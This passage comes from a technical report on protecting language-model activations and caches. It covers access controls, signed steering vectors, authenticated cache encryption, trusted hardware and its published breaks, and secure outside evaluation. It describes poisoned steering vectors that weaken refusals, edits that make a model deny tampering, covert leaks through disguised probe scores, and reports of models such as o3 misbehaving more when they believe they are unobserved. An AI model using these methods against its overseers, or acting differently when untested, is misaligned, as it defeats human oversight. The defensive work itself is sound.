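The results also depend heavily on the prompt. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights, which is closer to tampering with a cache. The model reported only 0.3% of injections by default, but 39.9% after it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. False alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. Even when the model denied an injection, its activations contained clear signs of it, though the last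 layers weakened these signs. A probe on the middle layers might therefore detect injections better than asking the model.

Training can raise the detection rate much further. Macar and colleagues cite work in which light fine-tuning let a model detect up to 95.5% of injections of concepts that weren't in its training examples, with no false alarms. The model named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. *Steering Awareness* (2025), which trained models on 500 concepts, found that detection depends on the strength and direction of the edit. An intruder could therefore look for edits that the model tends to miss.

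As with misuse probes, most alarms would be false if edits are rare. If someone edited 100 of 100,000 conversations, a model that detects 39.9% of edits with a false-alarm rate of 0.6% would correctly report about 40 edits and raise about 599 false alarms.

A more basic problem is that the edited model produces the report. An intruder who can change its answer to a medical question may also be able to make it deny the edit. In the experiments, researchers injected recognisable concepts and didn't try to hide them, so the results provide little evidence about an intruder who does. For now, a report from the model could be a reason to re-run a response on a trusted machine, but the lack of a report isn't evidence that the computation was unedited.

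## Which controls prevent unauthorised reading and editing?

An operator can prevent most unauthorised reading and editing of activations by limiting who has access, testing components before using them, and encrypting stored caches. Keeping out whoever runs the machine is harder because it requires trusted hardware, which researchers broke several times in 2025 and 2026.

Detection can't replace these controls. Copying activations doesn't change the model's answers, so re-running the model won't reveal the copying. An alarm about an edited answer may come only after the user has acted on that answer.

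### Permissions, limits and logs

The basic rule is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. A misuse monitor needs a probe's score but not the activations used to compute it. A program that applies a steering vector needs to write to one layer but doesn't need to return any activations to its user. If reading and writing require separate permissions, someone who steals the password for one can't use it to do the other.

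Read access to a single layer can expose a whole prompt through the inversion attacks. In Llama-3.1-8B, one layer's states for a 1,000-token prompt take about 8 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the weights. In May 2025, Anthropic announced that it limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights, which makes files as large as the weights slow to steal. A limit like that would hardly delay someone copying one user's activations.

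A fixed list of allowed operations is safer than an open-ended interface, but an allowed operation can still expose the whole state if callers control its inputs. Suppose a service lets callers supply their own linear probe and returns only the score. If the state is (3, −1, 2), the probe (1, 0, 0) returns 3, (0, 1, 0) returns −1, and (0, 0, 1) returns 2, so three requests reveal the whole state. A state with 4,096 numbers takes 4,096 requests. The operator should therefore choose the probes and let callers pick one by name.

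For edits, the list could give each approved vector's layer and maximum strength. A size limit should apply to the total change, because five edits of length 2 in the same direction can add up to a length of 10. Size limits mainly stop crude edits that would ruin the model's answers. The poisoned vectors in *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* were about as long as the clean ones in seven of eight cases, so no length limit could have separated them.

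If two people have to approve every edit in production, one stolen account can't change everyone's answers. Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its weights. Both people approving an edit should approve the exact file, layer and strength, or the first could swap the file after the second has agreed. They also need test results, since reading the prompts used to make a poisoned vector rarely reveals that it is poisoned.

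Even when access requires two approvers, they can collude. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) recommends layering technical restrictions, physical safeguards and contracts to defend against insiders and other attackers. The paper covers access by outside evaluators, but a company's own staff present much the same problem.

Deleting activations quickly limits how much a thief can take at once. With steady traffic, a store that keeps caches for an hour holds about 1/720 as much as one that keeps them for 30 days. But the model has to recompute the cache when a user returns after more than an hour.

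Logs help an operator find out who changed what, as long as an intruder can't rewrite them. The operator can make tampering visible by giving each entry a code computed from that entry and the previous code. For example, if the entries are 4, 7 and 2, and each code is the last digit of the sum of the entry and the previous code, the codes are 4, 1 and 3. If an intruder changes the 7 to a 5, the last code becomes 1. Real logs use cryptographic hashes, but an intruder who controls the machine could recompute those too, so the operator should regularly copy the latest code to a separate machine.

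Each entry in the edit log should record who made the edit, when, and which vector and strength they used. It shouldn't include the activations, because attackers could then steal prompts from the log too. The log covers only edits made through the official interface, so overwriting the graphics processor's memory directly leaves no entry.

### Signing and testing components

A digital signature lets a server check that a file hasn't changed since someone approved it. The approver computes a hash of the file and signs it with a private key, and the server verifies the signature with the matching public key before loading the file. In April 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a stable version of a model-signing tool that Google developed with Nvidia and the security company HiddenLayer.

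Operators should sign the model file, the steering vector and the serving image (the packaged software that runs the model). Ideally, one signature should cover all three, along with the vector's layer and strength, because a vector that is safe at a low strength may weaken refusals at a higher one. In the poisoning study, the attacker also supplied the recommended strength, choosing the one that produced the most harmful answers without making the output obviously faulty.

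A signature shows who approved a file, but not whether the file is safe. The publisher of a poisoned vector can sign it too. The operator therefore has to test the model with the vector applied, and sign the vector only if the model passes.

A poisoned vector can pass a test of its advertised job. Gemma's poisoned Spanish vector made the model answer in Spanish 11 percentage points more often than the clean one did, so a user comparing the two might have preferred the poisoned one. Testing with harmful requests is much more informative. The lowest compliance rate in the study for a poisoned vector was 20%, and even at that rate, a test with 20 requests has about a 99% chance of producing at least one harmful answer.

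Clean vectors also produced harmful answers, though the rate was below 11% in seven of the eight cases. A larger test, with and without the vector, would show how much of the harm comes from steering. If the vector makes the model much less safe, the operator shouldn't use it, whether or not somebody poisoned it.

A test of a steering vector has to match how the operator will use it. The poisoning study's main tests applied the vector only while the model processed the prompt, so those results might not hold for a service that also steers every new token. The test should also include jailbreak templates, since Li and colleagues' results show that testing with only plain harmful requests can miss problems. An attacker who knows the test could still design a vector to pass it.

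Production servers also shouldn't include functions that developers use to inspect or change a running model. In PyTorch, the software behind most open-weight models, a few lines of code called a hook can copy or replace a layer's output. vLLM has a development mode that lets requests run internal functions, and its documentation warns against using it in production. Removing such functions makes an intruder's work harder, but someone who can change the serving program can put them back.

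### Isolating and encrypting caches

The simplest way to protect cached prompts from other customers is to give each customer a separate cache. In vLLM, an operator can add a secret value to each customer's requests, and only requests with the same value share cached blocks. Separate caches increase costs because the model may have to process the same instructions again for each customer.

Unlike separation, encryption stops the company that stores the caches from reading them, as long as the company doesn't have the key. The operator should encrypt caches both in storage and when they move between machines.

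Encryption alone may not prevent tampering. One common method pairs each bit of data with a secret bit and flips the data bit only if the secret bit is 1. Suppose a cached number's sign bit is 0, for plus, and the secret bit is 1, so the stored bit is 1. If an intruder changes the stored bit to 0, decryption flips it to 1, for minus. The intruder can reverse the number's sign this way without knowing the key. Authenticated encryption prevents this by adding a keyed code that the software checks before decrypting the data.

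VeilKV, which Yi and colleagues proposed in November 2026 after breaking KV-Cloak, applies authenticated encryption to KV caches. It divides each cache into a public prefix and a private tail. The prefix contains text that the operator allows several requests to share, such as a system prompt, and VeilKV stores it once. The tail contains the user's own text, and its authentication code also covers the owner, a one-time request number and the key version.

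Each block's code depends on the previous block's code, as in the log example, and the tail's first code depends on the prefix's last one. If someone attaches a patient's private tail to a different system prompt, or moves it to another patient's account, the codes no longer match. Yi and colleagues tested VeilKV 493,640 times with altered data, false labels or shortened files, and it rejected every attempt before any restored data reached the model. It also rejected reused request numbers after a restart.

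They then measured the cost with Llama-3.1-8B on an A100, an older data-centre graphics processor.

| Operation | VeilKV, 32–63 tokens | VeilKV, 512–767 tokens | KV-Cloak, all lengths tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting a cache | 103 ms | 555 ms | 32–33 ms |
| Restoring it | 37 ms | 494 ms | 50–52 ms |

VeilKV is slower for long prompts mainly because it copies the cache to the main processor and encrypts it there, whereas KV-Cloak runs entirely on the graphics processor. The test also used 32-bit numbers, which make the cache twice as large as the usual 16-bit numbers would.

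Half a second is a long time to restore a cache of this size. By a rough calculation, an A100 could reprocess a 600-token prompt in about a tenth of a second at 16-bit precision, so discarding the cache and recomputing it might be faster than restoring it. A better implementation could probably close much of this gap.

VeilKV is a prototype. Its tests in a running vLLM server used two models, each with at most about 1 billion weights. The researchers simulated the hardware that would release its keys, and assumed that nobody could restore an old copy of its record of used request numbers. Like a checksum, VeilKV can't detect a cache that a user has poisoned through ordinary chat.

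### How trusted hardware releases keys

The model can't normally use an encrypted cache, so the serving program has to decrypt it. An administrator of the host machine could then read the cache or copy the decryption key. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to prevent this. On servers, the main ones are Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which protect virtual machines (software-defined computers that share one physical server). The processor encrypts each protected machine's memory and blocks access by the hypervisor, the program the host uses to manage virtual machines.

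Before sending any secrets, the customer needs to know that the remote machine has this protection and runs the right software. Remote attestation is supposed to show both. The details differ between manufacturers, but it works roughly like this:

1. The customer computes a hash of the approved software and gives it to a key server that the customer controls.
2. The rented machine starts, and its processor hashes the software before running it. The processor stores the result where that software can't change it.
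3. The software creates a private key, which stays in protected memory, and a matching public key. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it.
4. The key server sends a random number. The processor signs a report that contains this number, the software's hash and a hash of the public key. The random number prevents the host from reusing an old report.
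5. The key server checks the signature, compares the software's hash with the approved one, and makes sure that debugging is off. It also checks a separate report from the graphics processor.
6. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the keys for the model and caches with the machine's public key, and sends them.

If someone modifies the serving program to copy activations, the program's hash changes and the key server does not send the keys, so the caches remain unreadable.

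*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes attestation as a signed statement that the machine "actually ran the code that the customer wanted to run". That code may still be harmful. If the customer approved an image containing a poisoned steering vector, the hash matches and the machine gets its keys. If the program downloads the vector after it starts, the hash may not cover the vector, so the approved program should check the vector's signature before applying it.

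Attestation also has to cover the graphics processor, because it holds most of the activations. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, Nvidia released the H100 with confidential computing in 2023, and in May 2025 Google announced cloud services that use it. Nvidia also supports confidential computing on its newer Blackwell processors, where it covers the direct links between graphics processors.

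In a 2024 benchmark, researchers at Phala Network, which develops confidential-computing software, found that protection on the H100 reduced performance by less than 7% for most typical language-model requests. The slowdown was close to zero for large models and long texts. Most of it came from encrypting data moving between the main and graphics processors, so a service that often moves caches between them would probably slow down more. Phala has a commercial interest in a low figure, but the result makes sense because the graphics processor's own calculations run at nearly full speed.

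### How researchers have broken trusted hardware

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed that someone with physical access to a server and control of its operating system could defeat these protections with equipment costing less than $1,000 (*TEE.fail*, 2026). They placed a small device between a memory chip and the motherboard to record the encrypted data passing between them. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000.

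The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address to the same value. If an attacker has seen that a 5 written to a certain address is encrypted as "x9k", they can recognise a 5 when "x9k" appears there again, without breaking the encryption. Chuang and colleagues used this method to build a dictionary of the values that an Intel processor uses when it signs a report. They recovered a secret attestation key by matching what the processor read against the dictionary.

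With that key, they could sign false reports from any computer. They also passed off an Nvidia report from a different machine as their own, and ran a language-model application that appeared to pass attestation but had no hardware protection. A customer who trusted that result would have sent the keys, and the operator could then have read or edited every activation.

The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside a laboratory. The manufacturers didn't offer a fix. Intel maintains that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD said it planned no mitigation for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). In December 2025, AMD did release firmware against a different attack requiring physical access, although it considered that attack out of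 scope too (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

TEE.fail exploits a flaw in the memory-encryption hardware, which Intel told the researchers it couldn't change with a software update. Customers can instead check where the machine is. Intel suggests that owners use their machines' certificates to show which ones they control, and some services now release keys only to processors in approved data centres. This helps against a stranger with a server at home, but customers still have to trust the data centre's staff.

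A newer physical attack interferes with memory instead of reading it. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) describe a device they built that makes memory ignore selected write commands. The processor then reads the old data, which still decrypts correctly, and cannot detect that it's out of date. On Intel's TDX, the researchers used this to switch a protected machine into debug mode and forge attestation reports. The effect on AMD's system was more limited. The device costs less than $200, according to SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses*. Both companies again consider the attack out of scope.

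Attacks that need only software are more worrying for cloud customers, because a malicious host or a remote intruder could carry them out without physical access to the server. In 2026, two related attacks on SEV-SNP redirected messages inside AMD's processors. The first, *FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2026), let the host read and change a protected virtual machine's memory and forge its attestation report. Tom's Hardware reports that it worked every time.

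XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on the table that AMD's security coprocessor sets up to control who may access each part of memory. The attacker redirects the coprocessor's reads and writes to a device they control, so the setup appears to succeed but the real memory never receives the protections. The attacker needs control of both the hypervisor and the server's BIOS, the software that starts the machine.

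AMD treated Mior differently from TEE.fail because Mior doesn't require physical access. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* reports that AMD listed security firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers another update in December. AMD also planned a November update for Skyfall, another attack that lets a malicious host read protected memory. The Hacker News (2026) reports that AMD released updates in July and October 2025 for StackWarp, which lets the host run its own code inside a protected machine. Customers depend on their cloud provider to install these fixes, so the key server should also check the firmware version in each report.

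Some leaks don't require breaking the memory protection. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) concerns a host that infers secrets from the order and timing of a program's memory accesses. Intel says developers can prevent this by following its guidance for writing the protected software.

Attestation can also fail if the customer checks one machine and connects to another. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* describes research showing that an attacker can exploit a protocol used to set up these connections, letting the customer verify a genuine server and then diverting the data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none stopped the attack. The affected systems included Meta's private AI processing for WhatsApp.

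Trusted hardware is still useful because it stops an ordinary administrator from copying memory with standard tools and forces them to attempt a much harder attack. But most of these attacks require control of the host, and customers use a TEE mainly to protect themselves from whoever has that control. Customers with especially sensitive data should therefore choose a host they would trust to some extent even without a TEE.

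### Example: a clinic's chat service

Suppose a clinic runs Llama-3.1-8B on rented graphics processors to answer patients' questions. All requests share a cached system prompt of 1,000 tokens, and the service saves each patient's cache between messages. The clinic has also downloaded a steering vector that makes the model answer in Spanish.

| Access point | Control | Failure it stops | Remaining risk |
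|---|---|---|---|
| Staff accounts | Separate read and write permissions, two approvals for edits, protected logs | One stolen password changes every patient's answers | Two approvers collude or miss a problem |
| Steering vector | Safety test, then a signature covering the file, layer and strength | The vector weakens refusals, or someone swaps it after the test | It causes harm that the test didn't cover |
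| Model and serving program | Signed files, no debugging functions, attestation before key release | A modified program copies or edits activations | An intruder exploits a flaw in the approved program |
| Shared prefix cache | Authenticated encryption, with only the clinic's instructions in the prefix | Someone changes the stored instructions | Someone changes them in the graphics processor's memory after decryption |
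| Patients' saved caches | Encryption tied to each patient, deletion after an hour | The storage company reads a cache, or one patient receives another's | An intruder steals the keys from the serving program |
| Rented machine | TEEs on both processors, current firmware, a location check | An administrator copies the machine's memory | The host uses a physical attack or an unpatched flaw |

The steering vector is the easiest risk to remove. The clinic could delete it and add "answer in Spanish" to the system prompt, which would probably work about as well. If the clinic does need a vector, it could make one from its own examples, but it would still need to test that vector for safety.

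With VeilKV's prototype, restoring the saved cache of a patient's 600-token conversation might take the clinic about half a second. The clinic could instead save the conversation as encrypted text and recompute the cache when the patient returns. The text needs a few kilobytes instead of tens of megabytes, and the clinic probably has to keep it for its medical records anyway. The clinic could still share the cached system prompt across patients, because it contains nothing about any of them.

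The controls in the table don't catch mistakes the model makes without tampering, such as giving the wrong dose. The clinic needs medical checks for these, however it protects the activations.

None of these controls stops someone from editing their own copy of an open-weight model. The clinic can decide which software gets its keys, but a person who downloads Llama already has the weights and controls the machine. They can remove the signature check, turn off the logs and apply any vector they like.

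## How can outside evaluators be given access to internals safely?

An outside evaluator can study a model's activations without copying them or the weights. The evaluator's software runs alongside the model on protected machines and can send out only small results that both sides have agreed on. Engineers have tested several parts of such a system, but the main published tests either used an open-weight model or covered only the model's outputs.

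Evaluators want to see internals because some dangerous properties may not show in a model's answers. Developers fear that this access will leak their weights or design secrets. Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) points out that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to underperform or behave safely on those tasks alone. Tests also leak by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in the training data of about half of 31 models.

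### The case for looking inside

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that model outputs are becoming less reliable evidence because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Apollo, which tests models for deception, published it in May with AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing. Recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have written in their reasoning that they might be in a test. If models behave better when they recognise a test, good results may be weak evidence of how they behave in real use.

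In one experiment, Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. The rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being in a test, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

Evaluators who read only a model's written reasoning will miss cases where it recognises a test but doesn't write that down. Anthropic found unwritten signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written signs. When Anthropic suppressed the directions related to test awareness in the activations of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased.

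Apollo Research wants evaluators to get the model's raw reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, and permission to fine-tune. It also wants them to get activations by default if there is reason to suspect that the model recognises tests or underperforms on purpose. If a company steers its model during its own tests, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to steer it too.

The o3 result is good evidence that test awareness changes behaviour, but the researchers got it by editing text, so it is a stronger argument for access to written reasoning than for access to activations. The steering results are harder to interpret because Korznikov and colleagues found that even random vectors can weaken refusals. A model may therefore misbehave more because the edit disrupted it, not because it stopped treating the situation as a test. An evaluator could check this by steering with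 random vectors of the same size, but that also requires permission to edit activations.

### What developers could lose

Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. In February 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the full model, including the weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) use this case to illustrate accidental exposure in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google.

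Evaluators can learn secrets about a model without access to its weights. Charnock and colleagues warn that output probabilities can reveal a model's width, and that activations and gradients make it easier to reverse-engineer some of its parameters. An evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally pass know-how from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use a version of the model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Supervising evaluators also takes staff time and can delay a release.

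The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says that outside assessments can complement a company's internal safety work but not replace it, because internal teams know their systems better. That is a reasonable argument for having internal teams do most of the testing, but not for giving outsiders less access. If internal teams need activations to reach a conclusion, outsiders will probably need them to check it.

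The risk of reverse-engineering depends on what data the evaluator can take away. Solving for a layer's weights requires thousands of full activation vectors, which a probe's average score doesn't provide. An evaluator who receives activations from real conversations could also reconstruct users' prompts from them, so evaluators should use their own test prompts where possible.

Charnock and colleagues think technical, legal and physical safeguards can probably manage these risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that academics broadly agree that secure infrastructure can enable deeper access. It also reports that companies have put less in place than is possible.

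### Why "white-box" can mean different things

Two papers from January 2026 and the RUSI framework from May each define levels of access or audit. One of the papers, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), ranks audits by how much confidence they provide, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. The other paper and the RUSI framework rank access, along with the information that comes with it, from AL1 to AL3.

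| | Charnock and colleagues | Brundage and colleagues | Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest level | Prompts and outputs, sometimes with raw reasoning | Prompts, outputs, reasoning and logits | Prompts and final outputs |
| Next level | Viewing some activations and logits, ordinary fine-tuning | Grey-box access to important systems, removal of safeguards | Selected activations, logits, raw reasoning, fine-tuning |
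| Higher levels | Viewing and changing all activations, gradients, custom fine-tuning | White-box access to all models, then inspection of weights and hardware | Full access to activations, weights and training data |
| Main security concern | Reverse-engineering grows easier with depth | Leaks, theft or sabotage | Changing internals is the riskiest access |

Hurel and colleagues say they use Charnock and colleagues' levels, but they classify access to raw reasoning as grey-box, whereas Charnock and colleagues classify it as black-box. Of the three groups, only Brundage and colleagues include logits in their lowest access level.

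The more important difference is whether evaluators receive the weights. Charnock and colleagues' definition of white-box access lets the developer keep them, while Hurel and colleagues' highest level of access includes them. A company that promises "white-box access" could therefore mean either a supervised connection to the model or a copy of the weights, which an evaluator might lose.

Hurel and colleagues also rate the risks of each type of access, based on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate read access to internals as high-risk for model theft and accidental exposure, and write access as high-risk for tampering, bypassing safeguards, misuse and unauthorised access that continues after the evaluation. They rate ordinary queries as high-risk only for bypassing safeguards.

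These ratings are too broad to determine what an evaluator should be allowed to do with activations. The read category covers both activations and weights, even though copying the weights gives away the whole model and copying one activation doesn't. The write category covers both temporary activation edits and fine-tuning, which changes the weights. An agreement would be clearer if it listed permitted operations, such as "run these five probes on layer 20", instead of granting grey-box or white-box access.

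Audits that give more confidence also cost more. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million a year for the top two levels. In January 2026, they thought only AAL-1 was achievable immediately. They expected AAL-2, which includes using internals to check whether a model is deliberately underperforming, to become feasible by the middle of the year if companies invested in protecting their secrets. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027.

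### Running the analysis next to the model

With indirect white-box access, the evaluator sends the analysis to the activations instead of taking the activations away. Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a probe finds signs of test awareness on 10,000 prompts:

1. The evaluator and developer agree on the model, the analysis and the form of the results.
2. Protected machines load the weights, the prompts and the probe.
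3. As the model processes each prompt, the software passes one layer's activations to the probe.
4. The probe computes a score, and the software deletes the activations.
5. A separate program checks that the results have the agreed form and size before releasing them.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes an architecture of this kind with three main parts. Trusted hardware protects both sides' data from whoever runs the machines. A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator's software signals from the model without revealing the raw weights. A controlled exit limits what information can leave the system.

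The interface would save developers from building a new tool for each evaluator. However, a dishonest developer who controlled it could supply activations from a different, safer model. Attestation can show that the approved interface is running, but somebody still has to check that the model inside is the one the developer deploys.

The paper describes three ways to set up the system, so that developers and evaluators can choose whom to trust. It concludes that the trusted hardware is ready for production, but that engineers still have to build and test the interface. Its view of the hardware seems somewhat optimistic after the attacks of 2025 and 2026, at least if one side physically controls the machines.

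Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has tested part of a similar design. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) reports that the think tank ran GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion weights, on eight protected graphics processors and copied its activations with vllm-lens, a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The wider design would also let evaluators steer the model and examine its gradients.

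Protected hardware slowed the model by 33% to 38% with the tool attached, compared with 5% to 7% in ordinary use. Servers normally record the instructions for producing a token and replay them with one command. The tool has to turn this shortcut off, so the main processor sends hundreds of separate commands per token, and protected hardware delays these commands.

The 38% figure compares two runs that both lack the shortcut. In the same timings, the ordinary unprotected server took 0.445 seconds, while the protected one with the tool took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long. That's acceptable for many audits, but it makes large ones slow. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, which supplied the platform. They say a better tool could keep the shortcut for layers the evaluator isn't reading.

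### How much should leave?

Suppose an evaluator exports one full state for each of the 10,000 prompts, with 4,096 numbers per state and two bytes per number:

10,000 × 4,096 × 2 = 81,920,000 bytes

Exporting 8,192 bytes of activations for each of 10,000 prompts produces about 82 megabytes. If the evaluator exports a one-byte probe score per prompt instead, the total is 10 kilobytes. Somebody trying to smuggle out the 16 gigabytes of Llama-3.1-8B's weights would need 1.6 million exports of that size.

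But 10 kilobytes is enough to leak a 1,000-token system prompt (the developer's hidden instructions to the model), which takes up about 4 kilobytes. A dishonest evaluator's program could disguise the text as scores. Computers store letters as numbers, with "H" as 72 and "i" as 105, so the program could release the "scores" 72 and 105 to spell "Hi". If it could read the system prompt, it could export the whole prompt this way.

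Even a pass-or-fail verdict can leak information. A commenter on the LessWrong discussion *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing* describes a hypothetical AI auditor with secret orders to falsely report a violation if the company uses a certain training technique, and otherwise to report that everything is fine. Whoever gave the orders learns from the verdict whether the company uses the technique. The commenter suggests using five auditing models from different countries and releasing only what a majority supports, so that three would have to collude. The commenter also thinks that leaking a few bits may be acceptable.

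Averages can reveal individual results too. If the scores for four prompts average 0.5, they total 2. If the evaluator repeats the analysis without one prompt and the other three scores average 0.4, they total 1.2, so the omitted prompt scored 0.8. The exit program therefore has to limit repeated queries as well as the size of each result.

The developer and the evaluators can approve the code and the form of the results in advance, and software can enforce what they approved. This is better than having the developer inspect everything that leaves the protected machines, because inspection might reveal the tests. Rounding scores and limiting the number of runs would also reduce leaks. But researchers often don't know what to look for until they've explored the activations, and exploration is slow if each new question needs approval. The developer might therefore reasonably restrict what researchers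 do inside the protected machines less than what they take out.

### How NDIF shares one model among many researchers

Researchers use NDIF, the remote research service, by writing experiments in Python with a library called nnsight. An experiment might read layer 16, add a vector and return the model's new answer. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' 2024 design, nnsight turns the experiment into a graph, a list of operations and the connections between them, and sends it to the server. The server runs supported operations on the model instead of whatever program the researcher wrote, which makes it much harder to use an experiment to read the server's files.

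When several researchers share a model, the server can run their experiments one after another or combine their prompts in a batch. In a batch, each prompt has its own rows in the arrays of activations. If Ana's prompts use rows 1 to 3 and Ben's use rows 4 and 5, Ana's code should read and edit only those first three rows. Software enforces this separation, so a bug could let Ana see Ben's activations or change his results.

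NDIF protects its server and users, but it doesn't have to hide its models' weights, which are already public, so researchers can download raw activations. A company with a closed model could use the same kind of interface but would need to add strict limits on what data leaves its servers. NDIF's operators can also normally see the experiments, so an evaluator with a secret test would need further protection.

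### Hiding the test from the developer

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a test, announced by Google DeepMind in August 2026, in which neither the company nor the evaluator could see the other's secrets. AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts on subjects such as cyberattacks, weapons and self-harm. The prompts came from MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts about harmful content in a local context.

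Trusted hardware on Google's cloud held both the weights and the prompts. The PySyft software ran code only after both sides had approved it. If part of the code was a trade secret, its owner could hide that part, and PySyft would check that it called only functions on an agreed list, none of which could send data out. OpenMined, the non-profit that develops PySyft, explains in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that an earlier trial by Anthropic and the UK institute used only public assets, including the old model GPT-2.

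The Gemini test didn't fully follow this design. Trask and colleagues, who include staff of Google, AVERI and OpenMined, report that Gemini relied on proprietary functions that would have been too hard to replace. The evaluators therefore couldn't inspect or restrict all the code, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the attestation report.

A larger weakness is that Google both owned the model and ran the cloud, which gave it the control required for many attacks on trusted hardware. The arrangement probably protected the prompts much better than Google's ordinary interface would have, but AVERI still had to trust Google more than the term "double-blind" suggests. An independent host would reduce the need for that trust.

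The test shows that a leading company will load a proprietary model into a shared protected environment. It doesn't show that a company can safely give outsiders access to its model's activations, because the evaluators saw only the model's responses. Trask and colleagues say the main obstacle is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, not the cost of computing.

### What evaluators get now

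Outside evaluators often have little time and limited access. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. Some evaluators have recently received more time and a model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also told METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results, but outsiders can't easily check such a statement.

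Accounts of deeper access are less clear. Trask and colleagues write that many evaluators receive direct access to weights for some high-stakes tests, including tests that probe or steer activations, but that this access tends to go to people with close ties to the developer, such as its employees. They know of no outside evaluator that has received an unprotected copy of a frontier model's weights to keep a benchmark secret.

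The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, asks for "appropriate" access. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, about four times what the evaluators of Sonnet 4.5 had. The code lists activations, gradients, logits and reasoning, which Apollo Research reads as a standard for a company's own evaluators. Hurel and colleagues say that signatories also commit to giving independent evaluators access to internal components where appropriate. Even if they are right, "where appropriate" leaves companies a lot of room to refuse. Apollo Research wants EU guidelines to define state-of-the-art access, which would help settle this.

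In September 2026, Anthropic committed to embedding third-party evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators could still be limited to outputs, documents and interviews. To meet Apollo Research's request, the pledges would have to let evaluators read activations, and also edit them where the company steers its own models in tests.

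## How does activation access compare with prompting, fine-tuning and stolen weights?

Stolen weights are usually the worst loss for a developer, because the thief permanently keeps a working copy of the model. Users are normally in more danger from an intruder who reads activations than from one who steals weights, because the weights don't contain anyone's current conversations. Editing activations matters most when an intruder can reach the model in a running service but can't copy or replace it.

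The table compares typical attacks on somebody else's service.

| Access | What the intruder needs | What they gain | Whose data leaks | How long it lasts | How many users it affects | How easily the operator notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | An account | Answers the model should refuse, sometimes the system prompt | The operator's | One conversation | Usually only the intruder | Fairly easily |
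| Output probabilities | An account on a service that returns them | Facts about the model, clues to a hidden prompt | The developer's and the operator's | The intruder keeps what they learn | Usually none directly | With some effort |
| Fine-tuning | A training service, or the weights | A version that refuses less | Normally nobody's | Until someone deletes or retrains that version | Everyone who uses that version | Fairly easily on the provider's own service |
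| Reading activations | A position inside the running system, or stored caches | Prompts and personal traits | Users' and the operator's | The intruder keeps the copy | From one to everyone | Hardly ever from the answers |
| Writing activations | A way to change the running computation or its cache | Altered answers | Normally nobody's | Usually one run, longer in a shared cache | From one to everyone | With difficulty |
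| Weights | A way to copy a very large file | The whole model | People whose details the model memorised | The thief keeps the copy | None on the original service | During the copying, if at all |

### Prompts

Prompting needs the least access and is often enough to get a harmful answer, but it is less reliable for stealing instructions. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried 12 known ways of asking Llama-2-7B-Chat to reveal hidden text. On average, these recovered 0.15% of users' prompts exactly and none of the system prompts.

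A prompt normally affects only the conversation that contains it, although an attacker can poison some experimental systems that reuse caches between users. Prompt-based attacks are the easiest to monitor because the operator receives every prompt and can check it before the model answers. Someone who edits a cache directly leaves no suspicious prompt behind.

### What output probabilities reveal about the model

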